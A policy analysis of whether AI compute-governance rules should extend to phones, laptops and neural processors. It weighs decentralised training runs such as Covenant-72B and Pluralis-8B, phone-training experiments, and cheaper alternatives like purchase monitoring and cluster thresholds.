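Phones can't exchange data fast enough to act as one machine, so they would have to train many copies of a model separately and merge them from time to time. Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 copies would need about six times as many operations as a single cluster for the same result, a rough extrapolation from tests with up to eight copies. Even so, 340 H100s is probably too generous, because the table leaves out time spent waiting for data and assumes that every phone is as fast as a new flagship. The largest data centres of late 2025 had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

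### Heat, memory and slow connections

The measured speed already includes the effect of heat. Geyko and colleagues found that the phone slowed to about half its initial speed within minutes, and none of the pause schedules they tried recovered the lost speed. Training used about 4 watts, enough to empty a full battery in under four hours. Apple's software also allowed training only while the app was open and the screen was on, so an iPhone's owner would probably notice.

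Memory is a harder limit. The iPhone has 12 GB, but its software stops any app that uses more than about 6 GB. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 16 bytes per parameter for training a model from scratch, so a phone could hold at most 375 million parameters, even before counting the working data. Geyko and colleagues fitted a much larger model by compressing its weights to 4 bits, leaving them fixed and training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. This method can personalise an existing model but can't produce a new one.

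A single layer of a large model wouldn't fit on a phone. The 72-billion-parameter model described below has 80 layers, each of which would need about 14 GB, so a developer would have to split each layer among multiple phones. Data centres normally split layers only within one server, over links that carry hundreds of gigabytes per second. Xue and colleagues put typical home upload speeds at 5–10 megabytes per second.

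They propose a way around this, in which a central server sends each device a few rows and columns to multiply and collects the results. In their simulation, 512 devices process a batch of text for a 13-billion-parameter model in 16.6 seconds, compared with 33.6 seconds for one A100, the H100's predecessor. The 16.6 seconds is hard to believe, because another table in the same paper gives 1,037 seconds for the same model and batch size on 1,024 devices, 31 times as long as the A100 takes. The faster figure also seems to leave out most of the work. Each device receives ten rows and ten columns, so 512 devices would produce 51,200 results, but the full multiplication has 671 million.

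Laptops are a better prospect than phones. *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small training job took 3,510 seconds on a 2021-generation phone chip, 480 on a MacBook Pro and 250 on an Nvidia A5000 workstation card. The phone and laptop also used less energy than the card. But laptops have the same slow home connections as phones, and even a 1.3-billion-parameter model needed four laptops.

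### Training on a neural processor

The iPhone test used the graphics cores. NPUs are harder to train on because their makers design them for running models. *ShadowNPU* (2025) describes mobile NPUs as integer accelerators for inference, and *MobiLLM* (2025) notes that phone accelerators lack good support for the backward pass. Even for running language models, *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) found that software supports NPUs less widely than CPU and graphics cores.

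Some of this barrier is only software. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues extended the software on two Snapdragon phones so that the NPU could do most of the backward pass for an adapter (*First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, 2026). The backward pass reads the stored weights in the opposite direction, so their system rearranges the weights in small blocks on the chip to avoid storing a second copy.

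Precision was a bigger problem. In one model they tested, 4-bit weights ruined the gradients, the numbers used to update each weight. The NPU's 16-bit results can also overflow, and small values can round to zero, so the system rescales each row before sending it. The main processor still updates the adapter, and the base model never changes. A regulator should therefore not treat "inference only" as a permanent property of these chips, although nobody has used them to train a large model from scratch.

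### The largest runs over the internet

Of the two most informative recent runs, Covenant-72B used a few participants with powerful servers, while Pluralis-8B used many participants with one or more graphics cards each.

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Parameters | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training text | 1.1 trillion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
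| Hardware | At least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips per participant | Gaming and workstation cards, plus the L40S data-centre card |
| Participants | 16.9 on average, at least 70 in all | 330 contributor nodes, about 60 at a time |
| Efficiency | 94.5% of time spent computing | 63% of an H100 cluster's output per unit of rated speed |

The two efficiency figures aren't comparable, because Covenant's measures only how little time the chips spent waiting. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, kept waiting time low by having each participant train alone for 20 minutes and then send a heavily compressed update. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. Consilience 40B, trained over the internet in 2025, scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing.

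Pluralis-8B divided the model's layers into seven stages and passed compressed results between them. Each contributor needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second, which excludes every phone. Contributors had a median of 504 GB of ordinary memory, so many of these machines were probably servers rather than home gaming PCs. The company Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, and these held about 30% of the pooled computing power.

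Smaller runs used similar hardware. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a 2-billion-parameter model on 16 separate L40S cards, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a public 2025 run with 7.5 billion parameters. Despite the title of their paper, *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested their system on GPUs at several universities, with models of up to about a billion parameters.

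None of these projects reports using phones or laptop NPUs. Every card model in the Pluralis run has a TPP above 4,800, going by advertised speeds. A mandate with that cutoff would cover all of them if it dropped the exemption for chips not meant for data centres. The cutoff might need to be slightly lower to cover the RTX 5090 D as well.

### The case for a low cutoff

People who wanted to avoid a mandate could pool many weaker chips instead of buying a few powerful ones. Ansari points out that export controls can't detect this pooling. O'Gara and colleagues report that some buyers have already connected large numbers of gaming chips to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

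In *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to phones, which they see as a way to reduce large companies' control over AI. They calculate that 60,723 phones could "ideally" match the 2,048 H100s they say trained DeepSeek-V3. But they use the H100's 32-bit speed, and its matrix units are nearly 17 times faster at 16 bits. At the realistic speeds above, matching those H100s would take about 340,000 phones running day and night, before any loss from slow connections. They also concede that current phone chips are better suited to running models than training them.

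Replacing an H100 with phones would make no financial sense. At an assumed $500 each, the 165 phones needed would cost $82,500, about twice the price of a data-centre accelerator. Someone evading the rules would choose RTX 5090 gaming cards instead, because 2.4 of them equal an H100 by TPP and would cost about $9,400 at an assumed $4,000 each.

A stronger argument is that the technology is improving quickly. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle prevents training by volunteers. Pluralis has a commercial interest in this claim, but it has a sound technical basis. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data passed between stages but quadruples the computation within each stage, so larger models need less bandwidth per unit of computation.

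Epoch AI found that the computing used in training runs distributed over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. In late 2025, these runs used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models. If both trends continued, they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because past volunteer and cryptocurrency networks suggest that today's largest networks could grow only 30- to 3,000-fold.

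Growth in these networks also doesn't imply a role for phones, because better hardware tends to displace weaker hardware when places are limited. In the Pluralis run, the share of RTX 4090s fell from about 32% to 9% in a month as newer cards with more memory replaced them.

If small chips ever contribute to frontier training, it will most likely be through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training favours its better answers. Producing the attempts only requires running the model, and the devices don't need to exchange data constantly. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project, used more than 800 nodes to train a 32-billion-parameter model this way, and that producing the attempts took four times as much computing as the training itself. A model of that size still needs about 16 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, too much for a phone. A laptop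 could hold it but, assuming it reads 100 GB per second from memory, would generate only about six tokens per second when working on one answer at a time.

The remaining argument is that people could run dangerous models on their own devices. O'Gara and colleagues worry about AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons, although they propose hardware controls only for frontier development. Metering would be almost useless against this threat. A 3-billion-parameter model needs about 6 trillion operations to write a 1,000-token answer, which a 40-TOPS processor could in principle do in 0.15 seconds. Preventing harmful answers would require controlling which models a device can run, a much more intrusive policy than secure boot, attestation and metering.

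### The case against

O'Gara and colleagues argue that governments should concentrate on the handful of companies that train frontier models, because this is more practical and more desirable than regulating everyone else who uses AI hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) similarly describes large data centres as an attractive target for governance because they are easy to detect and few organisations own them. It says this could change if volunteers train models over the internet or if large companies spread a training run across several sites.

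Companies already have a reason to spread training runs across several sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that five gigawatts of power is hard to find in one place. Those sites would still contain data-centre chips, which a high cutoff covers.

Training a frontier model on phones would also take more phone owners than anyone could recruit in secret. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. A run 1,000 times larger, roughly at the frontier of late 2025, would need about 92 million phones working eight hours a night for 100 days, even with no losses from coordination.

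Metering might not detect the phones that took part. A phone that trained for eight hours every night would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a month, less than a sixth of the 10¹⁹ limit used earlier as an example of a privacy-preserving rule. Lowering the limit to 10¹⁸ would catch these phones, but it would also flag any owner whose NPU ran at full speed for 14 minutes a day. Inspecting phones more closely would require collecting the usage records that make metering a privacy risk, and a determined owner could probably still tamper with the meter.

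Supporters of a low cutoff could reply that hardware takes years to spread, so waiting until pooling worked would be too late. O'Gara and colleagues make a version of this argument for research, which they say can't be purely reactive. This is a good reason to develop meters and watch distributed training closely, but a weaker reason to put meters in phones now. Phones would need much more memory and far better connections before pooling them became practical, and regulators could see both changes coming.

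### Cheaper ways to address pooling

A mandate could exempt chips based on memory and connection speed, for example any chip that supports less than 24 GB of memory and has no dedicated link to other AI chips. This would exempt most phone and edge chips, but not laptop chips that support 32 GB or the flagship phone chips that support 24 GB. The rule should use the most memory a chip can support, since device makers often decide how much to install.

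Connection speed would not work as the only test, because recent gaming cards have no dedicated links and Covenant-72B was trained with upload speeds of 110 megabits per second. The memory limit would also need regular review, since new training methods keep reducing how much memory each card needs.

Monitoring bulk purchases would require no new hardware. Sellers could verify the identity of anyone who ordered, say, more than 500 gaming cards, much as banks check large customers. Ansari describes a similar proposal for cloud companies, which would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a legal threshold. Buyers could split their orders among several sellers, so the sellers would have to share records. Monitoring purchases would also miss volunteers who use cards they already own.

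A government could instead apply the rule to assembled clusters. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,500 H100s at 8-bit precision. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could use encrypted links to prove which other chips they are connected to, which would let an inspector verify a cluster's size. Only chips with fast links would need this feature.

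Cluster rules don't cover training runs spread over the internet. Covenant-72B had at most 20 contributors at a time. If each had eight B200s at an assumed 4,500 TOPS, their combined speed was under 1% of the executive order's threshold, and their connections were far too slow for them to count as a cluster. A threshold on the total computing used to train a model suits these runs better. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, wherever the chips are. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of that.

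A training run over the internet also needs a coordinator, and regulators could require that coordinator to keep records. Pluralis operated an admission service that checked each machine's memory, connection and software before letting it join. A coordinator in an uncooperative country could ignore this requirement, but it would still have to recruit participants openly.

Power monitoring could help find a warehouse full of small chips. At 4 watts each, 165 phones draw 660 watts, about as much as the one H100 they would replace. A phone farm would therefore be no easier to hide from an electricity company than an ordinary data centre of the same capability. However, the company couldn't tell from power use alone whether a site was training AI or doing other heavy computing.
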